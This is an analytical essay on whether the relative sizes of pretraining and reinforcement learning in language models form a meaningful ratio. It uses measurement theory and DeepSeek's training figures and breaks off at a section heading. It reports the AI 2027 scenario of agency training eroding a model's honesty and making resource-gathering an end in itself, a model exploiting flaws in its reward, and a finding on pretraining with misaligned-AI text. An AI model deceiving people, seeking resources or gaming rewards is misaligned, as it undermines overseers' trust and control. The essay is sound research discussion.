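# Whether pretraining and reinforcement learning can be compared as a ratio

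## The two training stages and the argument built on their ratio

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train them in two main stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human text. During reinforcement learning (RL), the network produces text, a program or a person scores it, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring text more likely. AI companies have shifted more of their computing power towards RL since 2024, and some people who think about the dangers of AI now reason from the relative size of the two stages. They infer that a model keeps most of the humanlike character it took from human text if RL is small relative to pretraining, and loses it if RL is large. This inference depends on the two stages having sizes that can be compared, which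 is far from obvious.

### From random weights to a base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities are called weights. Before training, the weights are random, which is called random initialization, and the model's output is close to noise.

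*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates next-token prediction with the phrase "Pleased to meet", where the next token in the training text is "you". If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, an untrained network gives "you" a probability of roughly one in 100,000, about the same as "gravel". The training software computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, so the loss here is about 11.5. The software then works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights a tiny step that way. After many steps, p might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

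Stock phrases only take a network so far. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, point out that predicting the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a procedure for multiplication. Another of their examples is a story. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David has been after the same job for months. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda knows, what David wants and how people behave when friendship and ambition collide. (In the continuation that they print, David gives her a lukewarm reference.)

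Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" adds George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

### What RL does to a base model

Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the base model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The model is still predicting text that somebody has supplied. In RL, the model instead repeatedly generates its own text, receives a score for it, and is adjusted based on that score.

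In *Lecture 5*, Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all primes below 20?", which has a checkable answer, 77. The model might generate four complete attempts, or rollouts, that end in 77, 78 (counting 1 as a prime), 75 (omitting 2) and 58 (omitting 19). A short program compares each final number with 77 and gives the correct rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, each rollout then receives an "advantage": its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then changes the model's weights to make the tokens of the correct rollout more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to their advantages.

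The model wrote all four attempts itself, and an outside check judged each one. Because that judgment applies to the whole rollout, training makes a clumsy detour that came before the right answer more likely, along with the useful steps. If all four attempts had failed, none would have differed from the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) gives the field's terms for the contrast between the two stages. Pretraining is off-policy because it fits a fixed outside dataset, while RL is on-policy because the model learns from its own generations. The "policy" is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs.

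The loop looks much the same at full scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied RL to a base model without SFT first. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company rewarded correct answers and a simple output format, but not the content of the reasoning. The reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For a later model, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

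This kind of training is called RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), because an automatic check produces the score. An older kind, RL from human feedback (RLHF), takes its scores from a separate model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Companies have used RLHF largely to make models pleasant and harmless to talk to, and RLVR to make them solve problems. The division isn't strict in practice, since Lambert notes that current training runs mix several kinds of reward.

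### The human prior and why it matters

A model's human prior is the set of concepts, habits and dispositions it acquires by learning to predict human text. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities someone holds before seeing new evidence. Here it means the tendencies a model has before RL begins.

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals no person would endorse. agarriga's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* summarizes the classic story, in which optimization pressure on proxies (measurable stand-ins for what people want) leads an AI to value things that humans do not. RL without pretraining gives this story some support, because any goal-directedness such a network has did not come from people. Marks and colleagues cite the networks that learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go from random initialization,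 without any human games to imitate.

By contrast, a language model already has representations of honesty, loyalty and embarrassment when RL begins, because human writing is full of them. RL can use these representations. If it does, Marks and colleagues expect even dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. People who inspect models for danger would then have some idea of what to look for.

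None of this makes the human prior benign. Human writing contains plenty of cruelty and fraud, and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, led to notably more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI led to less.

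### The ratio argument

The ratio argument starts from this picture and arrives at a forecast in four premises:

1. Pretraining instils the human prior.
2. RL pushes the model away from the human prior.
3. One quantity measures the size of both pushes, the push towards human text in pretraining and the push away from it in RL.
4. RL's share of that quantity predicts how much of the human prior the final model keeps.

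Let P be the amount of the quantity in pretraining and R the amount in RL. RL's share is s = R / (P + R), and the fraction of the human prior that survives is some function f(s). The crudest choice is f(s) = 1 − s, under which a model with a fifth of its training in RL keeps four fifths of its human prior. Hardly anyone would defend so exact a rule, but the argument only requires that f(s) falls as s rises. A writer can quote either the share s or the ratio R / P, since each determines the other.

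The premise that pretraining instils the prior has good support, including the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The premise that RL pushes away from it is true of some RL and doubtful for the rest. DeepSeek's mixed-language reasoning is a fair example of drift. Many RL algorithms counter drift by penalizing the model for straying from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek used a weak penalty and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference drifted too. RLHF often pushes a model towards a recognizable human type, the courteous and well-informed helper, and it would be odd to count all of that as distance from humanity.

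The premise about a common quantity is the easiest to miss. Someone can say that RL is now a fifth of training, and a listener can agree, without either asking what it is a fifth of.

### One form, two conclusions

People described RL as a portion of a whole before large language models existed. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with predictive learning as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry. Lambert thinks the comparison fits language models well, with pretraining as the bulk of the cake. But he says that for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, RL may now account for a larger share of training compute (the amount of calculation used) than the cherry suggests.

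A hopeful writer uses the cake analogy to argue that RL has contributed a small share, so the model remains mostly an imitation of people, with human failings and a fair amount of human decency. This would explain why agarriga finds current AIs "really nice and somewhat naive". But one can accept that observation, and even agarriga's thesis that alignment is basically happening, without any ratio.

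A worried writer can accept the same premises and look at the trend. On one version of the worry, imitating human text leaves a model with some niceness, and more RLVR dilutes it at a rate nobody has bounded well. The two readings are compatible, since a person may hold that today's models are mostly imitators and also that more RLVR will make them ruthless. On the dilution view, even a small RL share can be bad news. Models already show misconduct of the kind that reward-seeking would produce, and if a little RLVR is enough to cause it, much more RLVR should make it worse.

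*AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, tells the worried story in detail and includes a guess at what happens inside the company's models. In this account, the pretrained model is a harmless simulator of arbitrary authors. Further training then gives it one fixed identity, that of a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Next comes agency training, which rewards success at long and difficult tasks, and this identity begins to change. The model's concept of honesty loosens to allow convenient phrasing, and completing the task starts to matter more than telling the truth. Gathering information and resources, at first a means of being helpful, becomes an end in itself. A successor called Agent-4 goes through much more of this training, until the original identity is unrecognizable.

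Kokotajlo has tied this story to the ratio, saying that agency training starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in compute. The story is a forecast to test rather than evidence, and its authors call their account of the models' psychology speculation. Its mechanism also fits the ratio less well than his remark suggests. In the story, a conflict between honesty and a high score distorts the model's identity. Such a conflict could do damage while RL was still a small share of compute, and a large share might do little harm without one.

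Marks and colleagues start from a more hopeful hypothesis, which they call the persona selection model. Under this hypothesis, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training, the later stage that includes RL, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. If that is right, much of RL moves the model within the human prior instead of out of it.

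They think it may be right for two reasons. First, post-training so far may have taught models little that is fundamentally new. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-directed characters can score well by adapting one of them, which is simpler than building goal-directed behaviour from nothing. They expect the first reason to weaken as RL grows, and write that post-training on a massively larger scale will generally make models less similar to their base models. They are less sure whether it would also stop networks from reusing personas. They add that they did not find the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to what AI assistants do during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That is an impression rather than a measurement, but it counts somewhat against any simple rule that what is human in a model shrinks as RL's share of training rises.

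Both the hope and the worry assume that the effects of pretraining and RL can be measured in the same unit. The word "dilution" assumes this too. Water dilutes wine by a definite amount because both are measured in litres, but pretraining and RL have no obvious common unit. Arithmetic operations, training steps, bits of information and change in the weights are all candidates, but they can give very different answers for the same model. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training. By that estimate, a run that divides its hours evenly between the stages gets almost all its information from pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*,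 describe a further obstacle, which is that pretraining text is so vast and uncontrolled that researchers struggle to attribute a given behaviour to pretraining or to RL.

The premise that a single quantity measures both stages could be false, or it could have no definite meaning. It would be false if each candidate quantity were well defined in both stages but none tracked how far a stage moves a model towards or away from human character. It might have no definite meaning because pretraining builds a predictor out of noise, while RL changes what an existing predictor does. If "the size of the push" has no common meaning across those two jobs, then "RL is a fifth of what made this model" doesn't estimate anything.

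## What two quantities need before their ratio means anything

Measurements can show that a claim about a ratio is false only if the claim is meaningful. In measurement theory, which studies when relations between numbers reflect relations between things, a claim is meaningful if its truth or falsity doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Roberts (1985), quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, contrasts two claims. A person's claim to outweigh the elephant at the zoo is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit of weight. The claim that a room is twice as hot as the street is meaningless because its truth depends on the temperature scale. If the room is at 68°F and the street at 34°F, the claim is true in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the temperatures are 20° and about 1°, which would make the room about eighteen times as hot.

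The ratio argument needs a ratio that meets four conditions:

1. Both terms measure the same attribute.
2. The measure has a true zero, and amounts of it add up.
3. Arbitrary choices of description leave the ratio unchanged.
4. The ratio tracks how much of a model's human character survives.

A ratio that meets every condition except the last is still a valid number, but we can't conclude anything about human character from it.

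### The same attribute

Euclid defined a ratio as a relation in size between two magnitudes of the same kind. Clark University's *Definition 3*, a commentary on that definition, notes that mathematicians accepted mixed ratios, such as a distance over a time, only centuries later. Mixed ratios are useful, but they aren't shares. A cyclist who covers 60 kilometres in 3 hours has a speed of 20 kilometres per hour, but the distance and the time can't be added into a total, so neither is a fraction of the ride. RL's share of training, R / (P + R), requires adding pretraining (P) to RL (R), so both must be quantities of the same kind.

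Two quantities can share a name without being the same attribute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing light pulses are, strictly, two concepts. He allowed scientists to use one word for both as long as the two methods agree wherever both apply, and he wanted experiments to check this whenever a concept was extended to a new domain. Most philosophers find his theory of meaning too strict, but the advice about checking is good. Engineers use the words "steps" and "tokens" in both pretraining and RL, but this doesn't establish that a step in pretraining is the same kind of thing as a step in RL.

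### A true zero and amounts that add up

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in temperature, but zero is set by convention. On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, zero means none of the quantity. By Stevens's test, a scale isn't a ratio scale if one can add a constant to every value and the scale still works. Periods of time are therefore on a ratio scale, but calendar dates aren't. Celsius isn't a ratio scale either, so 60°C isn't twice as hot as 30°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is about a tenth higher.

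Amounts of training have an obvious zero, since a model can have had no RL at all. Zero is harder to define for human character. Stevens remarked that psychologists rank people by intelligence without having to define zero intelligence, and "how human is this model?" looks like the same type of question. But the ratio argument has a fraction in its conclusion as well as in its premises. Saying that a model "keeps four fifths of its human prior" requires measuring that prior from zero. With only a ranking, one could still claim that models with a larger RL share are less human than models with a smaller one, but not that a model keeps four fifths of its human prior.

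Additivity is a further requirement. For lengths, it means that the combined length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, write this as f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b), where f gives the length of a rod and ∘ stands for laying one rod after another. Stevens pointed out that a ratio scale can exist without any such operation. For example, lead is about eleven times as dense as water, but the density of a bucket containing both is not the sum of their densities. So the ratio R / P might be meaningful even if the total P + R is not, in which case RL could not be described as a fifth of the total.

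Quantities that generally add up may not do so in a given case. A person who walks 3 kilometres east and then 4 kilometres north has walked 7 kilometres, but is only 5 kilometres from home. Addition can also fail when quantities overlap. Luce and Suppes note that probabilities add only for events that can't both happen. Similarly, if 60% of households take one newspaper and 50% take another, the two papers don't reach 110% of households. If RL teaches a model something it already learned from human text, adding up what each stage taught counts that lesson twice.

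### Arbitrary choices of description

The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959) that a numerical claim is empirically meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, but the ratio of two lengths stays the same because the factor cancels.

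The simplest requirement is a common unit of fixed size. If Ann eats three slices of a pizza and Ben eats two, whether Ann ate more depends on the size of the slices. Cutting the pizza differently could reverse the ratio of slices without changing how much either person ate. Training steps have the same problem, because engineers decide how much data goes into each one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on measurement also describes a subtler problem that the physicist Ernst Mach raised in 1896. As thermometer fluids warm, their rates of expansion don't stay in proportion to one another, so two rises in temperature can be equal on one thermometer and unequal on another. Mach held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists choose one as the standard. A ratio between two training stages would have the same problem if it depended on a choice between equally good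 instruments.

Different quantities can give different ratios without any of them being wrong. A van can be nearly full by volume and nearly empty by weight. Similarly, Ord's estimate of the information that RL provides is far from an equal division of training hours, but the two don't contradict each other. Anyone who quotes a share therefore has to name the quantity and explain why that one bears on human character.

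### A ratio that tracks what survives

If you add a quarter of a litre of water to three quarters of a litre of wine at 12% alcohol, the result is very close to 9%. Volume is the right thing to measure here because the water only dilutes the wine. But if you add a spoonful of vinegar culture to a barrel of wine and leave it open to the air, there may be no wine left after some months, even though the spoonful is a negligible share of the volume. The volumes are equally well defined in both cases, but the bacteria in the culture feed on the alcohol and multiply.

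We need evidence from models, not just a careful definition of the ratio, to tell whether RL dilutes human character in proportion to the amount used, as water dilutes wine, or whether a small amount can transform the whole model, as a vinegar culture turns wine into vinegar. Even the weak rule that more RL leaves less human character, other things being equal, is an empirical claim that has to hold across models.

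### What "incommensurable" means

"Incommensurable" means "having no common measure", but most of its established senses don't fit two stages that fail these conditions.

In Greek mathematics, the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no length fits a whole number of times into both. They still have a ratio, which we now write as √2. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, observes that the two lengths share the scale of the real numbers. The original pair of incommensurables would therefore meet every requirement for a ratio.

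The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the word "incommensurable" a new use in 1962, for scientific theories whose concepts, methods and problems don't match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* illustrates this with the word "planet", which covered the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's. Kuhn insisted for decades that incommensurable theories can still be compared. His sense of the word doesn't apply to pretraining and RL, because the engineers who work on each talk about the same weights and probabilities and understand one another.

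In ethics, "incommensurable" applies to values, whereas the ratio argument is about amounts. Chang recommends the word for values that have no common unit, such as pleasure and fairness. Nobody can say that one is worth 20 units more than the other, though the two may still be ranked by importance. Chang keeps "incomparable" for options where neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" more strictly than Chang does, for options where neither is better and they aren't equally good. Its example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

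Chang's term "noncomparable" comes closest to describing a malformed ratio between pretraining and RL, where the attribute being compared doesn't apply to both stages. Chang calls the number four and dreams noncomparable with respect to tastiness because neither has a taste, so a comparison of their tastiness can't succeed or properly fail. Chang also insists that such verdicts are always relative to some consideration, so anyone who calls the two stages incommensurable has to say in what respect. Their electricity bills, for example, are as easy to compare as any other two bills.

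### Effort, distance and contribution

Suppose a builder spends 2,000 hours on a house and, years later, a renovator spends 500 hours on it. The renovator put in a fifth of the total hours. This ratio is valid because both quantities are hours of labour, zero hours means no labour, the two add up to a meaningful total of 2,500, and counting in minutes gives the same fraction. But you can't tell from the hours how much of the original house is left. The renovator may have spent all 500 on wiring, plaster and paint and left every wall in place, or may have gutted the building and rebuilt it behind the old front. A crew with an excavator might demolish the whole house in only 20 hours.

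Hours measure the effort each person spent, which is separate from the distance, meaning how much the house differs before and after the work. Say the builder put up 300 square metres of wall on bare ground, and the renovator knocked down 30 and built 30 somewhere else. Counting every square metre added or removed, the builder changed 300 and the renovator changed 60. If the renovator had rebuilt the wall in the same place to the same design, the effort would have been about the same but the distance would have been zero.

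People may also want to know how much each person contributed to the result. Suppose the house, excluding the land, is worth £320,000 before the renovation and £400,000 after it. The final value would be £80,000 lower without the renovator and £400,000 lower without the builder, since there would be no house to renovate. If each gets credit for the value that would be lost without them, the credits add up to £480,000, which is more than the house is worth. Dividing credit between causes that need each other takes a further rule, which can't be read off the timesheets.

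All three ratios appear in the debate about training, often under the name "share". Kokotajlo's remark about agency training overtaking pretraining in compute concerns effort. The premise that RL pushes a model away from the human prior concerns distance. "RL is a fifth of what made this model" sounds like a claim about contribution. The conclusion of the ratio argument concerns a different quantity, the fraction of the old structure that remains. In the house with the relocated wall, that is 270 of the original 300 square metres, or 90%. A surveyor could measure this from the walls without knowing how long anyone worked.

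### The case that the ratio is malformed

A critic can go further and argue that no choice of unit would make pretraining and RL comparable. An untrained network has no representation of honesty and no way to attempt a sum. Pretraining creates these things. RL then makes the model more or less honest, or better at sums, and every such description of RL's effect refers to something pretraining created. If someone added RL's exact weight changes to an untrained network, its output would change slightly but still be noise.

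Let θ₀ be the random weights, θ₁ the weights of the base model and θ₂ those of the finished model. RL's change is Δ = θ₂ − θ₁. We can write Δ as a list of numbers without interpreting it, but its effect on the model's character depends on θ₁. The same Δ could make one base model more candid and make another produce nonsense. Pretraining starts from θ₀, which has no character to change. On this view, pretraining creates the dimensions along which a model can be more or less human, and RL moves the model along them. Dividing the second by the first would be like dividing a move in chess by the rules of chess. The ratio has no meaningful size because the two terms don't share an attribute.

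This objection is serious, but RL's dependence on pretraining doesn't by itself make a ratio between them meaningless. The upper floor of a house can't exist without the ground floor, and its height is measured from the top of the ground floor, yet both heights are in metres and can be added. A 10% pay rise is defined only relative to the old salary, and people understand it. The critic has to show that the attribute being compared doesn't apply to one of the stages, which is plausible for some attributes (such as change in honesty) and implausible for others (such as arithmetic operations).

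### The reply from order

A defender of the comparison can answer that the two stages work in much the same way. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise ln p for a token that a person wrote, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The basic form of RL adjusts them to raise A × ln p for a token that the model wrote, where A is the rollout's advantage. With human-written tokens and A fixed at 1, the RL rule becomes the pretraining rule. Practical algorithms add refinements, such as limits on how far a single update can go, but both stages still consist of many small gradient updates to the same weights.

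Neither method has a fixed place in the training sequence. RL can start from random weights, as it did for the networks that learned chess and Go through self-play. Next-token prediction can start from a trained model, as when a developer continues training a base model on medical text. The usual comparison is between prediction that came first and RL that came second, so a difference between them could be due to the method or to the order.

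Suppose a Go network learns entirely by RL and is then trained briefly to predict the moves of human players. The effect of the prediction stage now makes sense only relative to what the network had already learned. For example, the network might become a little more cautious in the opening, but it learned how to play the opening through RL. The critic's argument therefore still works with pretraining and RL swapped, which suggests that much of the asymmetry between them comes from the order of training and would apply to any method used second.

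The reply doesn't remove the whole asymmetry, because language models need pretraining before RL can work. Two Go players moving at random still produce a winner and a loser, so RL has something to reward from the first game. But a random language model has almost no chance of answering a checkable question correctly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so every rollout would fail and RL would have nothing to learn from.

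Pretraining and RL also differ in method, whatever order they are done in. A body of human text is the same whichever network is trained on it. But RL is on-policy, so it tends to reinforce whatever the model already does fairly often, and ten thousand rollouts from one base model are different training data from ten thousand from another.

The strength of the objection depends on what the ratio compares. It doesn't apply to effort, because a company can add up the arithmetic operations in both stages without knowing what either stage did to the model's character. For distance, it rules out measures that presuppose a working language model, but not those that apply equally to a random network. It is strongest against contribution, because RL without pretraining would have produced no useful language model, just as the renovator alone would have produced no house.

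Measurement theory may offer a way to compare even the contributions of pretraining and RL. Archimedes studied balances on which a light object far from the pivot holds up a heavy one close to it, so that weight and distance, though different attributes, trade off in their effect. Additive conjoint measurement generalizes this idea by building scales for two attributes from their joint effect, without having to physically combine amounts of either one. Researchers could try this by varying the amounts of pretraining and RL independently and recording one disposition, such as how often a model admits a mistake. If a given amount of extra RL always offset about the same amount of extra pretraining, that exchange rate would provide a common unit for that disposition. At a minimum, the method requires that more RL push the disposition in the same direction whatever the amount of pretraining.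 If RL made lightly pretrained models less candid and heavily pretrained ones more candid, no additive scale could represent both effects, and the critic would be right, at least about candour.

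## Compute, steps and scored examples as measures of training effort

Effort is the easiest of these quantities to measure because developers keep records of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published fairly complete records for both stages of one model. It pretrained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and then applied RL to it without SFT in between, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This RL run produced the model's large gain on the AIME. Because only RL separates the two models, the size of the RL run can be divided directly by the size of the pretraining run. The result is about 4% by one measure of size and less than one in a million by another.

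### The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens and 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for the RL run on the same type of chip, which is 3.8% of the pretraining GPU-hours.

An optimizer step is one update of the weights. The RL run had 10,400 steps. DeepSeek didn't state the number of pretraining steps, but its other figures imply it. The company trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and raised the number of sequences per step from 3,072 to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens, which took roughly 15,000 steps. After that, each step covered about 63 million tokens, so the remaining 14.3 trillion tokens took about 228,000 steps. Pretraining therefore took about 243,000 steps, and the RL run had 4.3% as many.

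One can also count how often the model's output was compared with a standard. This happened 14.8 trillion times in pretraining, once for every token, but only once per rollout in RL. With 512 rollouts per step, the RL run had about 5.3 million scored rollouts, or one for every 2.8 million tokens of pretraining.

| Quantity | Pretraining | RL | RL ÷ pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 3.8% |
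| Arithmetic operations (estimated) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Optimizer steps | about 243,000 | 10,400 | 4.3% |
| Steps weighted by learning rate | about 45 | 0.031 | 0.07% |
| Scored outcomes | 14.8 trillion | 5.3 million | 0.00004% |

### GPU-hours and arithmetic

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Running a token through a network takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and working out how to change the weights takes about 4 more. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for any given token. Pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

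The research group Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the RL run soon after DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. It assumed 8 FLOP per weight per token, because DeepSeek-V3 needs extra arithmetic to generate long texts, and estimated an average rollout length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's charts. With 5.3 million rollouts, those figures give 21 billion tokens and 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 0.2% of pretraining. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the rollouts became much longer in the last fifth of the run, after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. Even if the average were 10,000 tokens, the ratio would stay below 1%.

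Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, nearly a fifth of pretraining. DeepSeek hadn't published the number of rollouts per step, so Epoch AI assumed 65,536, based on the company's earlier work, and warned that this was the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. DeepSeek later published the number as 512. Outside estimates of RL's share can evidently be wrong by a factor of a hundred, even when the estimator knows the model's architecture and shows the full calculation.

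The ratio in GPU-hours is up to twenty times the ratio in FLOP because chips do less arithmetic per hour during RL. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens of a document at once, since the whole document already exists. When a model generates text during RL, it has to finish each token before it starts the next. DeepSeek's software also moved models in and out of the chips' memory between the phases of each RL cycle. In an analysis of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their maximum arithmetic speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL. DeepSeek's gap appears to be wider.

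GPU-hours meet some of the conditions for a meaningful ratio. They measure the same attribute in both stages, have a true zero, and add up. But if DeepSeek had used faster software to generate the same rollouts and make the same updates, the GPU-hours and the ratio would have fallen, even though the finished model would have been identical. FLOP largely avoid this problem, which makes them the better unit of effort. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts RL compute into an equivalent number of tokens of next-token training. By the same reasoning, the R1-Zero run used as much arithmetic as pretraining on 28 billion tokens, which DeepSeek's pretraining cluster would have processed in two and a half hours.

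That conversion is valid as accounting, but the two stages use FLOPs for different things. In pretraining, nearly all the arithmetic goes into learning from existing text. RL divides it among generating rollouts, updating the weights, and scoring if the scorer is a neural network. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) held the total RL compute budget fixed and varied how runs divided it among these activities. Performance depended on the division, and the pattern was visible only when the researchers counted each activity separately. With the same budget, a larger model also got fewer rollouts and updates, because each token took more compute.

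Compute doesn't determine how far RL moves a model away from human character. If a fault in the answer checker gave every rollout the same reward, every advantage would be zero, and the model would stay essentially unchanged no matter how much compute the company used.

DeepSeek also trained a model of 7 billion weights by RL with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The model's reasoning stayed in one language throughout the run with the reward, but mixed languages more and more as training continued in the run without it. So two runs of the same kind can differ in how far they drift from normal human writing, and a count of the compute would not show this difference.

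### Optimizer steps

The ratio in steps is close to the ratio in GPU-hours only by coincidence. A step took about 11 GPU-hours in pretraining and 10 in RL, although the pretraining step covered about 30 times as many tokens.

The number of steps also depends on how engineers divide up the data. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512, and updated the weights after each batch. If it had made one update for all 8,192, the same rollouts would have taken 650 steps and the ratio would have been 0.3%. If it had instead kept pretraining at the original 3,072 sequences per step, pretraining would have taken nearly 1.2 million steps and the ratio would have been 0.9%. Changing the batch size does affect training a little, but the extra steps would not have given DeepSeek-V3 five times as much pretraining, because it would still have been trained once on the same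 text.

Steps also differ in size. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. DeepSeek used a learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for most of pretraining, lowered it to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ by the end, and used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for RL. Weighting each step by its learning rate reduces the ratio of RL to pretraining from 4.3% to 0.07%. This comes closer to measuring the total size of each stage's updates, but it doesn't measure how far the weights moved overall, because updates in different directions can cancel out.

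Equal numbers of RL steps also have unequal effects. DeepSeek tracked how often R1-Zero wrote "wait" in its reasoning, a sign that it was reconsidering something. The word was almost absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. Anyone who measured this halfway through and assumed it grew in proportion to steps would have badly underestimated the final frequency.

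The effect of a given number of RL steps also depends on the reward. In the last RL stage for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. It had found that with more such steps the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward, raising its score while its performance on programming problems fell.

### Counting scored outcomes

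Some people argue that pretraining would still shape a model more than RL even if RL took a large share of compute, because RL produces so few scored outcomes. In pretraining, the model makes one scored prediction per token. In RL, a typical task might take 1,000 tokens and produce a single score. If RL accounts for a fraction s of all training tokens, then pretraining supplies an average of 1 − s scored outcomes per training token and RL supplies s/1,000. The two are equal when s = 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. By this argument, RL would have to make up about 99.9% of training tokens, rather than half, to shape a model as much as pretraining does.

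The person who proposed this calculation thinks it probably overstates the share RL would need. With DeepSeek's figures and 4,000 tokens per rollout, the break-even share is even higher, at 99.98%, and DeepSeek would have had to repeat the R1-Zero run 2.8 million times to match the number of predictions in pretraining.

The main reply is that training applies each rollout's single score to every token in it. About 21 billion tokens contributed to updates in RL, compared with 14.8 trillion in pretraining. That ratio is 0.14%, about 4,000 times the ratio of scored outcomes.

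The reply is correct about the algorithm, but it doesn't show that 0.14% is the right number. The roughly 4,000 tokens of a rollout share one score, so they can't count as 4,000 separate pieces of evidence about what works. The original argument also understates the effect of a single score, which changes the probability of a long series of choices. The two counts measure different things, and neither measures how much a model changed.

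Another problem with counting scored outcomes is that the total depends on conventions. DeepSeek trained its model to predict two tokens ahead as well as one, so one could double the 14.8 trillion figure. A vocabulary of shorter tokens would yield more predictions from the same text. In RL, a developer could score each line of a solution instead of the final answer, which might multiply the number of outcomes by fifty without improving the model. Some of the 5.3 million scored rollouts also contributed nothing to training, because all the attempts at a question succeeded or all failed.

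"Scored" means different things in pretraining and RL. Pretraining compares each prediction with the right answer, whereas an RL check only passes or fails a rollout, without showing what a better one would look like. Bridgman worried about this practice of using one word for two operations without testing whether they agree.

If each stage of training shaped a model in proportion to its number of scored outcomes, RL would account for less than a millionth of R1-Zero's shaping, and the model should have been almost indistinguishable from its base model. Instead, its accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose fivefold. Mathematical skill is probably a special case, since the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge. Even so, this means that a few outcomes can have a large effect when they act on something pretraining has already built. The same could hold for a model's character.

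### Where one stage ends and the other begins

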